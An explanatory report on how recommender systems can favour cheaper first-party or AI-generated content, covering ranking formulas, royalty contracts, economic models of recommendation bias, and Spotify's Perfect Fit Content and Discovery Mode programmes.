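# When platforms generate the content they recommend: margins, user welfare and recommender objectives

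## How platforms rank content and what each item costs them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. Streaming services, shops, search engines and social networks all depend on one because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse. Services such as Spotify and Apple Music offer more than 100 million tracks, according to *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024). Some recommenders present a ranked list. Others play the next song, and a listener who does nothing in effect accepts the recommendation.

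Platforms usually pay someone for the content their users consume, and the amount varies by item. A record label expects royalties on a chart hit, but the platform may own a quiet piano piece that could fill the same three minutes, perhaps because it commissioned the piece for a flat sum or generated it with an AI model. Content that the platform owns, commissions or generates is first-party content, and content that other people supply is third-party content. When a platform has both, its choice of what to show also determines what it pays. How strongly this tempts the platform to favor content that costs it less depends on how it computes its rankings and, at least as much, on the terms of its contracts.

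### From catalogue to ranked list

Scoring every item at every visit would take too long, so a recommender first gathers perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. The code that X (formerly Twitter) has released for its main feed gathers posts by accounts the user follows and posts found by searching the wider network.

The system then estimates how likely the user is to play each candidate to the end, like it, skip it or buy it. A common method is collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from those of people with similar histories. Calvano and colleagues describe the usual starting point as a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each item, in which typically only 1 to 5 per cent of the cells hold a rating. The system looks for two smaller tables, one with a few numbers for each user and the other with a few for each item,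 whose product is as close as possible to the known ratings. That product also fills in the missing ratings. If a user's numbers are (0.9, 0.2) and a song's are (0.8, 0.1), the predicted rating is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Collaborative filtering has no listening data to use for a song that nobody has played, such as one the platform has just generated. Content-based filtering avoids this problem by comparing attributes such as genre or performer, and most large services combine the two.

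The system then combines its predictions into one score per item and sorts by it. What users do with the result becomes data for the next round. In general form, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i) + λmᵢ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. In the optional last term, *m* is the item's margin, the amount the platform keeps when a user consumes the item, and λ (lambda) sets how much the margin counts. The whole expression is the recommender's objective, the quantity it is built to maximise.

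X describes its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, which is the formula without its last term. Actions that suggest a user would reject a post carry negative weights, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. A blog analysis of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, puts the weight of a like at 0.5 and of each second spent on a post at 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. It also lists five adjustments that X applies after the sum. The blog is a minor source and platforms change these weights often, but the orders of magnitude give some idea of the trade-offs engineers make.

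An imaginary music service offers two tracks. It keeps 30 per cent of the revenue from a licensed stream and all of the revenue from a first-party stream.

| | Licensed track | First-party track |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing to the end (weight 1) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Chance of saving to a library (weight 2) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Chance of skipping (weight −1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score from predicted actions | 0.60 | 0.56 |
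| Margin | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Score with λ = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The first-party track ranks first, although the licensed track would serve the listener slightly better. This happens whenever λ exceeds 0.04 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.057. If the first-party track had scored only 0.40 on predicted actions, λ would have needed to exceed 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.286, to put it first. A small margin weight therefore changes the order only when tracks have close scores, but a catalogue of 100 million tracks has many such cases.

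Researchers have built profit into rankings in other ways too. Ricketts (2009), in *Maximizing profit using recommender systems*, shifted an ordinary recommender's output towards profitable items, but limited how far it could move from the original. *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* (2019) ranks items by the chance of a purchase multiplied by the profit from it, and its developers tested the method on real customers of a commercial shop. Multiplying by profit is more aggressive than adding an adjustment for it. An item that earns twice as much profit as another ranks higher if it is more than half as likely to sell.

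How a platform earns money shapes what it wants its ranking score to achieve. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a survey of 135 papers, notes that a retailer gains directly when purchases shift to profitable goods, an advertising-funded service wants clicks, and a subscription service wants engagement because engaged customers tend to stay. It also warns that recommendations tilted too far towards profitable items can erode users' trust and eventually drive them away. Spotify tells investors in its *20 F Filing*, the annual report for 2025, that it frequently accepts lower short-term profit for the sake of the user experience. This is Spotify's own account of its motives, but the commercial reasoning is sound enough. The next section covers when the fear of losing users outweighs the saving.

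### Margin effects without a margin term

An outsider can't rule out the influence of margins just because a platform's ranking code contains no λ. Staff still compile playlists and fill slots on the home page, and a manager can give them a target for first-party content. Margins can also affect which tracks become candidates for ranking, and a neutral score makes no difference to a licensed track that was never on the list.

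Experiments are perhaps the least visible way for margins to influence rankings. Platforms test changes to their recommenders on a fraction of users before adopting them, and De Biasio and colleagues list a shift in sales towards more profitable items among the standard yardsticks. Suppose a team tries twenty changes a year, finds that most make no measurable difference to listening time, and keeps those that happen to raise the margin. After a few years the software would behave much as if someone had programmed it to prefer cheap content, even though nobody had.

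A platform can also help its own items by describing them well. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025), in *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, explain that content-based filtering favours items with complete, well-structured metadata, and that a platform knows exactly which metadata its system uses. Its products therefore get early exposure and clicks, which collaborative filtering then uses to recommend them further. Outside suppliers often submit less complete metadata, so their items miss this early exposure and the clicks that follow. Although the ranking formula treats every item alike, the result resembles self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks or displays its own products more favourably than its rivals' products.

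### Engagement and user welfare

The predicted actions in the score (clicks, plays, watch time and return visits) are all forms of engagement. User welfare is how well off users are by their own considered judgement. The two overlap, since people mostly play music they like. But engagement can be high without making users better off, as when someone watches for two hours and later wishes they had gone to bed, or when a playlist keeps running in an empty room and the service logs every track as a success.

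Users' preferences are hard to measure because users can only react to what a platform has shown them. More fundamentally, users may have no settled preferences to measure. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, assume well-defined preferences for their argument but concede that real users may not fully know their own preferences and that a recommender can change them. Someone who has heard a year of generated piano music may come to like it, but a platform cannot tell from play counts whether that person is better off. Making a recommender's objective match user welfare is called recommender alignment, and a later section covers the experiments.

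Fletcher and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic departure from the recommendation that would maximise the user's utility, including the tendency to over-recommend items that are already popular. Here, "recommendation bias" means only such departures made because they profit the platform. If the predicted actions were a fair guide to what the listener wanted, the licensed track in the table lost its place because of this kind of bias.

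### Four ways of paying for content

Whether such a bias is profitable depends on the marginal content cost, the extra amount the platform pays when users consume one more unit of an item. This cost varies greatly between contracts.

Music services mostly pay royalties from a pool of revenue. Spotify tells artists that roughly two-thirds of its music revenue goes to royalties, about four-fifths of that for recordings and the rest for songwriting. It divides the money by stream share, the fraction of all listening that goes to a given supplier, so an artist with 1 per cent of a country's streams brings in 1 per cent of the recording royalties there. Because there is no fixed price per play, an extra song played by a subscriber hardly changes Spotify's total bill and affects only how the money is divided. Steering listeners to first-party tracks saves money immediately only if those tracks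 count towards total streams and the platform keeps the royalties they would have earned.

Real contracts are more complicated than this. Spotify's filing describes royalties on subscriptions as generally the greater of a percentage of revenue and an amount per user. Some licences also contain what the company calls anti-steering and non-discrimination provisions. The filing does not give their terms, but the names suggest that licensors anticipated platforms steering users toward cheaper content.

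Under a fixed licence fee, by contrast, the platform pays an agreed sum to offer a film or podcast for some period, however many people choose it. The marginal content cost is zero, so steering users elsewhere saves nothing until renewal, when the platform can offer less for a title its users have drifted away from, or drop it.

With a commission on sales, the seller pays the platform rather than the reverse. Suppose a marketplace takes 15 per cent of a 20-euro sale, or 3 euros, and can sell its own version at the same price for a profit of 5 euros. Steering the customer to its own version immediately earns it an extra 2 euros. If the profit on its own version were only 2 euros, steering would earn it 1 euro less than the commission. Platforms also differ in how often they face this choice. Garcia Pires and colleagues note that eBay is purely a marketplace, while Amazon itself accounts for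 roughly 40 per cent of sales on its platform.

Under the fourth scheme, the platform pays creators a share of the advertising income their content attracts. Spotify has agreements of this kind with podcast publishers, some with guaranteed minimum payments. Here steering does save money immediately. If the creator's share is half, a first-party item that attracts the same advertising income doubles what the platform keeps, and one that attracts only 60 per cent as much still leaves the platform with more than before. There is no saving where the platform pays the creator nothing, as with most posts on most social networks.

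### What a shift in listening is worth

Suppose a music service has revenue of 100 and a royalty pool of 70, leaving a gross margin of 30. Its recommender then moves 10 per cent of all listening to tracks that draw no royalties. If the pool shrinks in proportion, the service pays 63 instead of 70, and its gross margin rises to 37. In general, the saving is revenue times the royalty rate times the share of listening moved, here 100 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 7.

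This assumes that no subscribers cancel. But with royalties now at 63 per cent of revenue, cancellations would have to cut revenue from 100 to about 81 before gross profit fell back to 30.

If the contract instead fixes the pool at 70, the service saves nothing, because the remaining rightsholders divide the same 70 among fewer streams and each stream earns more. Spotify has applied a rule that works this way. Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to earn recording royalties. Tracks below that threshold had together been earning about $40 million a year, and Spotify says that this money now goes to the other tracks, with no change in the size of the pool.

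Guaranteed minimum payments fall in between. If the service in the example had promised its licensors at least 66, its saving would be 4 instead of 7. Spotify estimated its future commitments under content licences at €2.7 billion at the end of 2025. It says the extra cost of unmet minimums has not been significant so far for most of its royalty agreements.

The round numbers are close to Spotify's actual figures. Spotify's *Q2 2026 6K Filing* (2026) shows quarterly revenue of €4,777 million and a cost of revenue of €3,181 million, a gross margin of 33.4 per cent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Spotify Q3 2026* (2026) gives 33.0 per cent for the following quarter. If two-thirds of the second-quarter revenue went to royalties, and the royalty pool shrank in proportion, each percentage point of listening moved to royalty-free tracks would save Spotify about €32 million a quarter, compared with second-quarter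 operating income of €655 million. The €32 million is an upper estimate, since not all of Spotify's revenue comes from music.

These savings arise when the platform generates the tracks itself and no one else has a claim on the streams, or when an outside supplier accepts less than the ordinary rate. AI music that outsiders upload at the ordinary rate doesn't increase the platform's margin, however much of it there is. If the 10 per cent of listening moved to songs that people outside the company made with AI tools and uploaded through an ordinary distributor, those uploaders would collect 7 of the 70, everyone else would divide 63, and the platform would still pay 70. Other musicians would bear the loss, which is why Spotify warns that mass uploads can dilute the royalty pool.

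The computing cost of generating tracks reduces the saving. If the first-party tracks in the example cost 2 to generate, the gross margin rises to 35 instead of 37. The computing cost per play depends mostly on how often a track is played. Suppose a track costs 3 cents to generate and each play saves 0.3 cents in royalties. The platform recovers the cost on the tenth play, and the computing cost per play continues to fall towards zero with further plays. It loses 2.7 cents on a track that it generates for one listener who plays it once. Spotify includes cloud computing in its cost of revenue, alongside royalties, so the cost of running such a generator would probably reduce the same gross margin that the cheaper content was meant to raise. The cost of developing the model would more likely count as research and development, which gross margin excludes.

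## When a cheaper item is worth recommending

Cheaper content saves a platform money only as long as users keep paying. If recommendations get noticeably worse, users may cancel, refuse to pay as much, or start choosing items themselves, and each reaction eats into the saving. Economists have worked out this trade-off mainly for subscription services that pay a royalty on every unit of listening or viewing. Their results apply where steering really does lower the bill, and not where a platform owes a fixed pool of royalties whatever its users play. (Jeon and Drugov, in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, analyse the slower incentive under fixed licence fees, which the Netflix section takes up.)

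### The royalty gap

Gambato and Sandrini (2025), in *Dance to My Tune!*, model a music service with no competitors and two suppliers. They built the model to study Discovery Mode, Spotify's offer of extra promotion in return for a lower royalty, but they start from a baseline in which nobody can buy promotion. Supplier *a* receives a royalty πa for each unit of listening time, and supplier *b* receives πb, which is at least as high. Users want some of both, and their ideal mix gives a share λ, less than half, to the cheaper supplier *a*. (Here λ is a share of listening, not the margin weight in the earlier ranking formula, and π is a royalty, not a profit.)

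Users listen in two ways. When they listen actively, they pick every track and the service cannot interfere. When they listen in the background, the service picks, and it can raise *a*'s share from λ to λ + ξ. The number ξ (xi) is the bias. Unbiased listening is worth v(λ; 0) to the user, and biased listening is worth less, v(λ; ξ). Choosing tracks takes effort, so a user who spends a share α of listening time on active listening bears a cost of kα²/2. After paying the subscription fee F, the user is left with

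U = αv(λ; 0) + (1 − α)v(λ; ξ) − kα²/2 − F

The user sets α to make U as large as possible, which gives

α = [v(λ; 0) − v(λ; ξ)] / k

With no bias, α is zero and users let the service choose what plays. As the service distorts the mix more, users choose more for themselves.

The service charges the highest fee at which users still subscribe. Users get nothing if they stay away, so this is the fee that brings U down to zero:

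F = v(λ; ξ) + [v(λ; 0) − v(λ; ξ)]² / 2k

The second term is what users win back by choosing for themselves. Profit is the fee less the royalties:

profit = F − λπa − (1 − λ)πb + (1 − α)ξ(πb − πa)

The last term is the saving from steering. In the background share of listening, 1 − α, the service moves ξ units from *b* to *a* and saves the royalty gap on each one.

Suppose the service now introduces a very small bias, starting from none. Each unit of bias saves πb − πa in royalties and lowers the fee by |∂v/∂ξ|, the rate at which the mix loses value for users. Active listening plays no part yet, because α is still practically zero. Steering therefore pays only if

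πb − πa > |∂v/∂ξ|, measured at ξ = 0

An item with a lower royalty is worth recommending only if the royalty gap exceeds what users lose from the first small departure from their ideal mix.

### A worked example

Gambato and Sandrini illustrate the result with a user value that falls in a straight line, v(λ; ξ) = v(λ) − γ|ξ|. The condition becomes Δ > γ, where Δ = πb − πa, and the most profitable bias is

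ξ = k(Δ − γ) / [γ(2Δ − γ)]

In this example, γ = 0.3, k = 0.4, λ = 0.2 and πb = 0.7. The table shows three royalties for the cheaper supplier, with all amounts of money given per user.

| | πa = 0.6 | πa = 0.3 | πa = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty gap Δ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Most profitable bias ξ | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Share of listening that is active, α | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Cheaper content's share of all listening | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
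| Fall in the fee | 0 | 0.072 | 0.119 |
| Royalties saved by steering | 0 | 0.085 | 0.216 |
| Gain in profit from steering | 0 | 0.013 | 0.097 |

At πa = 0.6 the gap of 0.1 is smaller than γ, so the service does not change the mix. At πa = 0 the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 1.1), or about 0.48. The fee falls by about 0.12, royalties fall by about 0.22, and profit rises by about 0.10. The cheaper content rises from a fifth of all listening to half.

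The zero-royalty column extends the paper, which assumes that both suppliers receive something. It is the limiting case of content that the platform owns outright and can play at no extra cost. The platform would also save money on such content without steering anyone. If it replaced a supplier who charged 0.6, it would save 0.12 on the fifth of listening that went to that supplier anyway, and the 0.10 from steering comes on top. (One printed profit formula in the paper's linear case adds the royalties on *b*'s share instead of subtracting them. The slip does not affect the optimal bias.)

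Steering makes the service worth 0.12 less to users, partly because the mix is worse and partly because they now spend effort correcting it. The price they pay also falls by 0.12, so their surplus is zero in every column and doesn't reflect the worse service. Supplier *b* loses 0.22 and the platform gains 0.10, so total surplus falls by 0.12.

The royalty-gap condition applies only if the fee falls when the platform steers. If the fee stays the same and users value the service enough above its price to keep subscribing, they bear the loss themselves and the platform gives up no income. Its saving is (1 − γξ/k)ξΔ, which is largest at ξ = k/2γ, or 0.67 in the example, however small the gap. Even at πa = 0.6, where the platform had no reason to steer when the fee fell, it would now gain 0.03 per user while each user lost 0.15. This case seems to me more realistic in the short run, because subscription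 prices rarely change with the quality of a playlist from month to month.

### Small gaps and empty threats

In the straight-line case, the first misplaced track reduces user value as much as any later one. This assumption is probably too strict. Someone whose ideal mix is 20 per cent piano music will hardly notice 21 per cent. If user value is smooth around the ideal mix, its slope there is zero, so any royalty gap satisfies the condition.

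*Streaming platform and strategic recommendation bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2022) uses a smooth loss of this kind, and a working paper of the same title (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) sets out the mathematics. Users differ in their ideal mix of suppliers A and B, and each loses t times the square of the difference between their actual and ideal share of A. If B's royalty exceeds A's by Δ, the platform raises A's share by Δ/(Δ + 2t) for every user, or up to 100 per cent for those who already prefer A. With t = 0.3 and royalties of 0.6 and 0.7, the shift is 0.14 and the fee falls by only 0.006. The platform gains only about 0.007 per user, but it still steers users at a royalty gap where the straight-line model predicted no steering.

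Bourreau and Gaudin then let the suppliers set their own royalties. If the platform always recommends each user's ideal mix, it needs both suppliers, and each can charge up to the full value of the service, v, which leaves the platform with nothing. If the platform can steer, each supplier has a reason to undercut the other, and both royalties fall to t, provided t is less than v. With v = 1 and t = 0.3, the platform then earns 0.7 per user. Since the royalties are equal, the platform has no reason to steer, and every user gets the ideal mix. An auditor would find no recommendation bias, even though the ability to steer had cut the suppliers' income by 70 per cent.

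In 2014 the online radio company Pandora made a similar deal with Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, agreeing to play Merlin's recordings more often in return for lower royalty rates.

### What bias does to quality

So far the content has been fixed. In *Recommenders' Originals*, Aridor and Gonçalves (2022) ask how steering changes what suppliers choose to make. *The Social Network Mixtape*, Aridor's 2022 doctoral thesis, contains a full version of their model. An independent producer and the platform each make one item, which turns out either good or bad. Each can make a good item with probability *q* at a cost of *q*². Users see how much each producer has invested but not how the items turned out, which the platform can reveal through its recommendations. Users follow a recommendation only if they expect to do at least as well as by ignoring it, so the recommendations have to be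 credible.

The platform can favour its own item heavily and users will still follow its recommendations. Say the independent producer has invested 0.6 and the platform 0.4. Honest recommendations would give users a good item 76 per cent of the time, since at least one of the two is good that often. The platform can instead recommend its own item whenever it is at least as good as the rival's, and also in four out of nine cases where its own is bad and the rival's is good. It then recommends its own item 80 per cent of the time. A user who receives that recommendation has no reason to switch, because each item now has a 50 per cent chance of being good. Overall, users get a good item 60 per cent of the time, the same as if they had ignored the recommendations and always picked the independent producer, so the platform's information increases its market share without benefiting users. If the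 platform invests at least as much as the independent producer, it can recommend its own item every time.

In the model, subscription revenue rises with the quality users expect, and the platform and the independent producer split it according to their shares of consumption. The independent also earns money elsewhere, for instance from concerts or cinemas. When the platform starts producing, it takes part of any extra revenue from the independent's quality, which discourages the independent from investing. But the independent can also win back market share by investing more, which encourages investment. The second effect outweighs the first when outside income is large enough to support high quality in the first place.

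The table gives the chance that a subscriber gets a good item, calculated from the thesis's formulas. The first number in each row measures how much revenue the platform can generate, and the second how much the independent producer can earn elsewhere. An unbiased recommender always recommends the better item and, if the items are tied, picks either with equal probability.

| Platform revenue, outside revenue | Only the independent produces | Platform produces and steers | Platform produces, unbiased recommendations |
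|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the platform shuts out its independent rival, which stops seeking platform revenue and invests only 0.05. The platform invests 0.25, and users are worse off than before it entered. A rule requiring unbiased recommendations reverses this loss to users.

In the second row, the independent has a strong business elsewhere and responds to the bias by raising its investment from 0.85 to 0.96. The same rule does harm here because, under unbiased recommendations, an extra unit of quality wins only half as much market share, so the independent invests less and users get a good item less often. In the third row, the platform invests 0.95 to take the whole market. When the rule makes that impossible, the platform cuts its investment to about 0.48, and the independent's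 extra investment does not quite make up for the cut.

In the published article, Aridor and Gonçalves conclude that compulsory neutrality benefits users if the platform's revenue potential is large enough, but can cause significant losses if it is not. The third row, which comes from the thesis version, is an exception, and the loss there is small. Aridor and Gonçalves favour targeted restrictions over general ones, which bears on the European rules against self-preferencing. According to the thesis, the results do not carry over directly to shops such as Amazon, where users pay for each item.

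In that model, both producers pay the same for quality and the platform favours its own work. *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2024) describes a platform that produces no music but still has a reason to steer users away from the better supplier. Two labels sell albums directly to listeners and also license them to the platform, at a royalty equal to the album price. The label with better music can charge more, so its music costs the platform more. If the intensity of listeners' tastes is 1 and the quality advantage is 0.3, the labels would charge 1.1 and 0.9 under unbiased recommendations. By moving listening towards the weaker label, the platform reduces demand for the better one until both charge 1. The better label's earnings fall from 0.605 to 0.5 and the weaker label's rise from 0.405 to 0.5, so neither has any reason to invest in quality.

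Listeners and the better label can both limit this bias. Listeners may buy the album instead of subscribing, and they tolerate less steering as the quality gap grows. The better label may withdraw from the platform, but it then reaches only the listeners who already know it. In the example, the threat of withdrawal restrains the platform only if more than about 83 per cent of listeners would know the label without the platform's help.

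### When the platform's own content is nearly free

When an AI model generates the content, πa in the royalty-gap model falls close to zero, so the gap is πb minus a small computing cost. Gambato and Sandrini point out that an expensive label can defend itself by signing the cheaper label's artists, which makes listeners more sensitive to steering. That defence fails against a generator, which has no artists to sign.

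Generating content can also be more profitable than buying a supplier. In Bourreau and Gaudin's model, a platform that owns A's content pays no royalties on it, and B responds by doubling its royalty from t to 2t, as long as v is at least 2t. The platform then steers users towards A so strongly that half of them hear only A. With v = 1 and t = 0.3, its profit rises from 0.70 to 0.85. That gain of 0.15 equals the royalties A used to earn, so a platform that bought A at a fair price would gain nothing overall. A platform that could generate an equivalent catalogue for almost nothing would keep the 0.15. B's income would halve even though its royalty doubled, because its share of listening would fall from a half to an eighth.

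In Aridor and Gonçalves's model, the effect of cheaper production depends on what has become cheaper. In an appendix to the thesis, the independent producer has a cost advantage because platforms are assumed to be new to production. AI generation may reverse that advantage. If platform revenue were 0.5 and quality cost the platform a quarter of what it cost its rival, the platform would invest until its item was certain to be good. It would take the entire market, and users would be better off than ever.

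Suppose instead that generation is free but yields a good item only 35 per cent of the time, and that the platform cannot improve on this. Platform revenue and outside revenue are both 0.5. Without the platform's content, the independent producer would invest 0.5. When the platform has its own content, winning back a share of its market would cost the independent producer more than it would bring in. The producer therefore invests only 0.25, for its outside customers, and the platform recommends its own item every time. Users are worse off because they get a good item 35 per cent of the time instead of 50, whereas free content of excellent quality would displace the independent producer without harming them.

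In the 2024 model, the platform's service consists of mixing the two labels' content, so it closes if either label withdraws. Here too, a catalogue of its own would change the result, because the platform could carry on without a label and the label's threat to leave would be weaker.

### Leaving, switching and noticing

Users in these models react smoothly and immediately. Real cancellations are slower and harder to trace, while the platform saves on royalties at the next payment. Listeners can also skip a song they dislike without leaving the service, which Gambato and Sandrini argue makes biased selection less risky for a streaming platform.

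Platforms steer less when users can easily choose for themselves. In the royalty-gap model, the optimal bias is proportional to k, the effort of active listening, so reducing that effort by a fifth reduces the bias by a fifth. If active listening took no effort, users would choose every track themselves and the platform could not steer at all. Bourreau and Gaudin reach a similar result for users who can search for their ideal mix. The platform limits its steering just enough that nobody searches. With t = 0.3 and a royalty gap of 0.7, a search cost of 0.03 reduces the shift towards the cheaper supplier from 0.54 to 0.32.

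None of the models includes a second streaming platform. Competition could lower prices without reducing bias. If a rival offered users a certain surplus, the platform in the royalty-gap model would have to cut its fee by that amount. The cut would be the same at every level of bias, so the most profitable level would not change. Competition restrains steering more directly where services charge similar prices and users compare the recommendations. Even then, it may not protect users fully. Garcia Pires and colleagues cite work by Motta (2023) in which self-preferencing reduces total welfare even though the platform is not indispensable, because the practice keeps consumers from better or cheaper alternatives.

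All of this assumes that users notice when the mix gets worse. Gambato and Sandrini's listeners do not expect bias in background music, but they respond to it by choosing more tracks themselves and paying less. If they noticed nothing, α would stay at zero and the fee would not change. With royalty-free content, the platform would raise the bias to its maximum of 0.8 and play nothing from supplier *b*. Royalties would fall from 0.56 to zero, and each user would lose 0.24 in value. Aridor and Gonçalves's credibility limit would also fail, because it depends on users knowing how much each producer has invested, and few people know who made the music playing in the background.

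In a case before the US Copyright Royalty Judges, who set royalty rates, Pandora described two studies in which its science team changed the core recommendation algorithms to test how listeners react to steering. Shapiro, the company's expert witness, concluded that Pandora could steer towards or away from each major record company's music without a significant negative reaction from listeners. He judged that deals on Merlin's terms would be profitable with any of the three majors, even with 30 per cent steering instead of 15. Bourreau and Gaudin note from the same testimony that the changes had very little effect on total listening hours, and that in most cases the effect was not statistically significant.

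Pandora had an interest in this result, because showing that it could steer listeners strengthened its case for lower royalties. The experiments also moved listeners between commercially released recordings, so they are weak evidence of how listeners would react to generated ones. And people may have enjoyed the music less even though their listening hours held steady.

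## Spotify's commissioned mood music and discounted royalties

Pandora's experiments suggested that listeners tolerate a good deal of steering, and Spotify has run two programmes that benefit from this tolerance. In one, production companies supply inexpensive music for its mood playlists. In the other, Discovery Mode, artists and labels accept a lower royalty on some streams in exchange for promotion. Spotify advertises Discovery Mode on its website, but most of what outsiders know about the mood music comes from journalists.

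### Perfect Fit Content

Spotify internally called its mood-music programme Perfect Fit Content (PFC). The journalist Liz Pelly described the programme in *The Ghosts in the Machine* (Harper's, 2025), after more than a year of interviewing former employees and musicians and reading internal records and Slack messages.

After years of rumours, a claim spread in July 2017 that Spotify was filling its relaxing playlists with cheap tracks of its own making. The company called this "categorically untrue, full stop", but it did not deny putting such tracks on its playlists. Later that year the music writer David Turner used streaming data to show that tracks from Epidemic Sound, a Swedish supplier of stock music, had largely replaced those by Brian Eno, Jon Hopkins and other well-known artists on the playlist "Ambient Chill".

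In 2022 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter compared streaming data with documents from STIM, the country's copyright collecting society. Its reporters found that about twenty songwriters were behind more than 500 "artists", whose thousands of tracks on Spotify had been streamed millions of times. The invented biography of one, Ekfat, described a classically trained Icelandic beat maker who released music only on limited-edition cassettes until 2019. An Ekfat track has since passed four million streams.

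Pelly's explanation for why this music kept appearing on Spotify's own playlists starts with costs. In the mid-2010s Spotify paid about 70 per cent of its revenue to labels and publishers and had yet to make a profit. A source close to the company told Pelly that Spotify's own research had found that many users wanted a soundtrack for studying or dinner and had no particular artist in mind. Pelly infers that managers saw little reason to pay full royalties for music people only half listened to. Spotify's internal description of PFC does mention the financial benefit: "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins".

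After at least a year of trials, Spotify presented PFC to its playlist editors in 2017 as one of its new bets for becoming profitable. A former employee recalled that a few months later a new column appeared on the dashboard where editors checked plays, likes, skips and saves. The column, at the top of the page, showed how far each playlist had adopted PFC. A team called Strategic Programming eventually took over the programme and had ten members in 2023. By then staff were monitoring several hundred playlists, more than 150 of which consisted almost entirely of PFC, including "Deep Focus", "Cocktail Jazz", "Bossa Nova Dinner" and "Deep Sleep".

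Spotify disputes several parts of this account. The table sets its answers beside the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Spotify's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify valued the tracks for their margins | Documents: the description above, and a reference to "high margin (PFC) licensors" | Harper's reports none |
| Staff tried to raise PFC's stream share | Documents: Slack messages analysing quarterly growth and discussing how to increase streams | Denies it, and says it is "data driven in all that we do" |
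| Managers pressed editors to use the tracks | Recollection: former employees describe requests that grew more insistent. Document: a message asking staff to "prioritize" a new supplier, Myndstream | Denies that it encouraged staff to add PFC, and says its licences promise no playlist placement |
| Editors objected, and Spotify brought in others who minded less | Recollection: former employees. Document: a Slack discussion of whether PFC was fair to other artists | Denies that editors were discontented |
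| The artists were inventions | Dagens Nyheter's comparison, and interviews with musicians | Says that musicians have used pseudonyms for decades |

Some of Spotify's answers are compatible with Pelly's account. Production companies made the recordings, so the 2017 denial was narrowly true, and a platform can favour a supplier without promising it anything in a contract. The denial about stream share is harder to accept, because members of the team discussed in writing how to increase it. The claim that editors were pressured depends mostly on the memories of several former employees, who told similar stories but spoke anonymously, and some of whom had disliked the programme. The message about Myndstream supports them, although its writer gave the innocent reason that a new partner should get some early feedback.

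Managers also told staff that there was too little music for these playlists. Pelly found this unconvincing, since Spotify already had plenty of ambient, jazz, classical and lo-fi recordings.

Pelly reports no royalty rate for PFC, so its value to Spotify is uncertain. If Spotify paid half the ordinary rate for PFC, moving one percentage point of listening to it would save about €16 million a quarter at Spotify's 2026 revenue, half of what royalty-free tracks would save.

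Spotify could save more directly on listeners who don't subscribe. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026), an economic study of Spotify's recommendations, notes that Spotify's 2011 contract with Sony set a minimum payment for each play on the free, advertising-funded service. Where that minimum applied, Spotify paid less whenever a play went to a cheaper supplier. Spotify has since renegotiated, and the current terms are not public.

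### How musicians made the tracks

A jazz musician who recorded for one of the suppliers under a one-year contract described the routine to Pelly. The production company sends him links to the playlists it is targeting. He writes tunes to match, often lying on the couch, and a small group then records about fifteen of them in an hour or two, mostly in single takes. The most common instruction is to play more simply.

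A composer for Epidemic Sound typically received about $1,700 and gave up ownership of the recordings. Epidemic splits streaming royalties equally with its musicians, but this composer's royalty cheques were smaller than those for his other music. The company refuses to work with members of performance-rights organisations, which collect money for songwriters when broadcasters or venues use their work. Another supplier offered a musician a couple of hundred dollars up front for ambient recordings. That seemed good pay for a few hours' work, but one of the tracks later drew many millions of streams.

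Such terms help explain how a supplier can afford a lower royalty. It pays most of its costs before the first stream, so extra plays are profitable even at a reduced rate, and Spotify's playlists can deliver millions of them.

Most of the musicians were critical of the arrangement, but not all of them felt cheated. The jazz musician compared the job to playing at weddings, and the Epidemic composer said it paid better than successful independent labels. PFC gave some musicians work but took playlist income from others. One former editor thought AI could probably do the same job, a possibility discussed in the section on AI-made music.

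### Whether listeners noticed

According to one of Pelly's sources, the people running PFC wanted to keep replacing tracks as long as the metrics rose, because "if the user doesn't notice, then it's fine". If plays, skips and saves hold steady after a replacement, the new tracks have not annoyed enough listeners to affect these measures, which is useful for a company worried about cancellations to know.

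A low skip rate is a poor guide to user welfare on mood playlists because it can be a sign of inattention as much as approval. Skipping a track takes attention, and people choose these playlists when they have little to spare. A person who has fallen asleep to "Deep Sleep" will not skip anything, and someone studying may sit through a dull piece because reaching for the phone would be more disruptive.

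Listeners also can't react to music they never heard. Someone who might have discovered Jon Hopkins through "Ambient Chill", and later gone to a concert, can't know what they missed because of the replacement. Spotify's dashboard, as Pelly describes it, doesn't measure that loss either.

A person who wants an hour of quiet piano music may be unable to tell a commissioned piece from any other and may not care who wrote it. Replacing other music with commissioned tracks does that listener little harm. Spotify could find out how many such listeners there are by telling a random group where the tracks came from and letting them choose between the PFC playlist and an older version. Pelly reports no such experiment, and one former editor said colleagues had worried about how little the company told users.

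### How Discovery Mode works

Spotify announced Discovery Mode in 2020. An artist or label selects songs to promote, and Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms behind its personalised playlists. According to the terms that Gambato and Sandrini quote, Spotify takes a commission from an enrolled song's royalties on streams in "Discovery Mode contexts" but not on streams elsewhere. The song still earns the full royalty when a listener searches for it and plays it.

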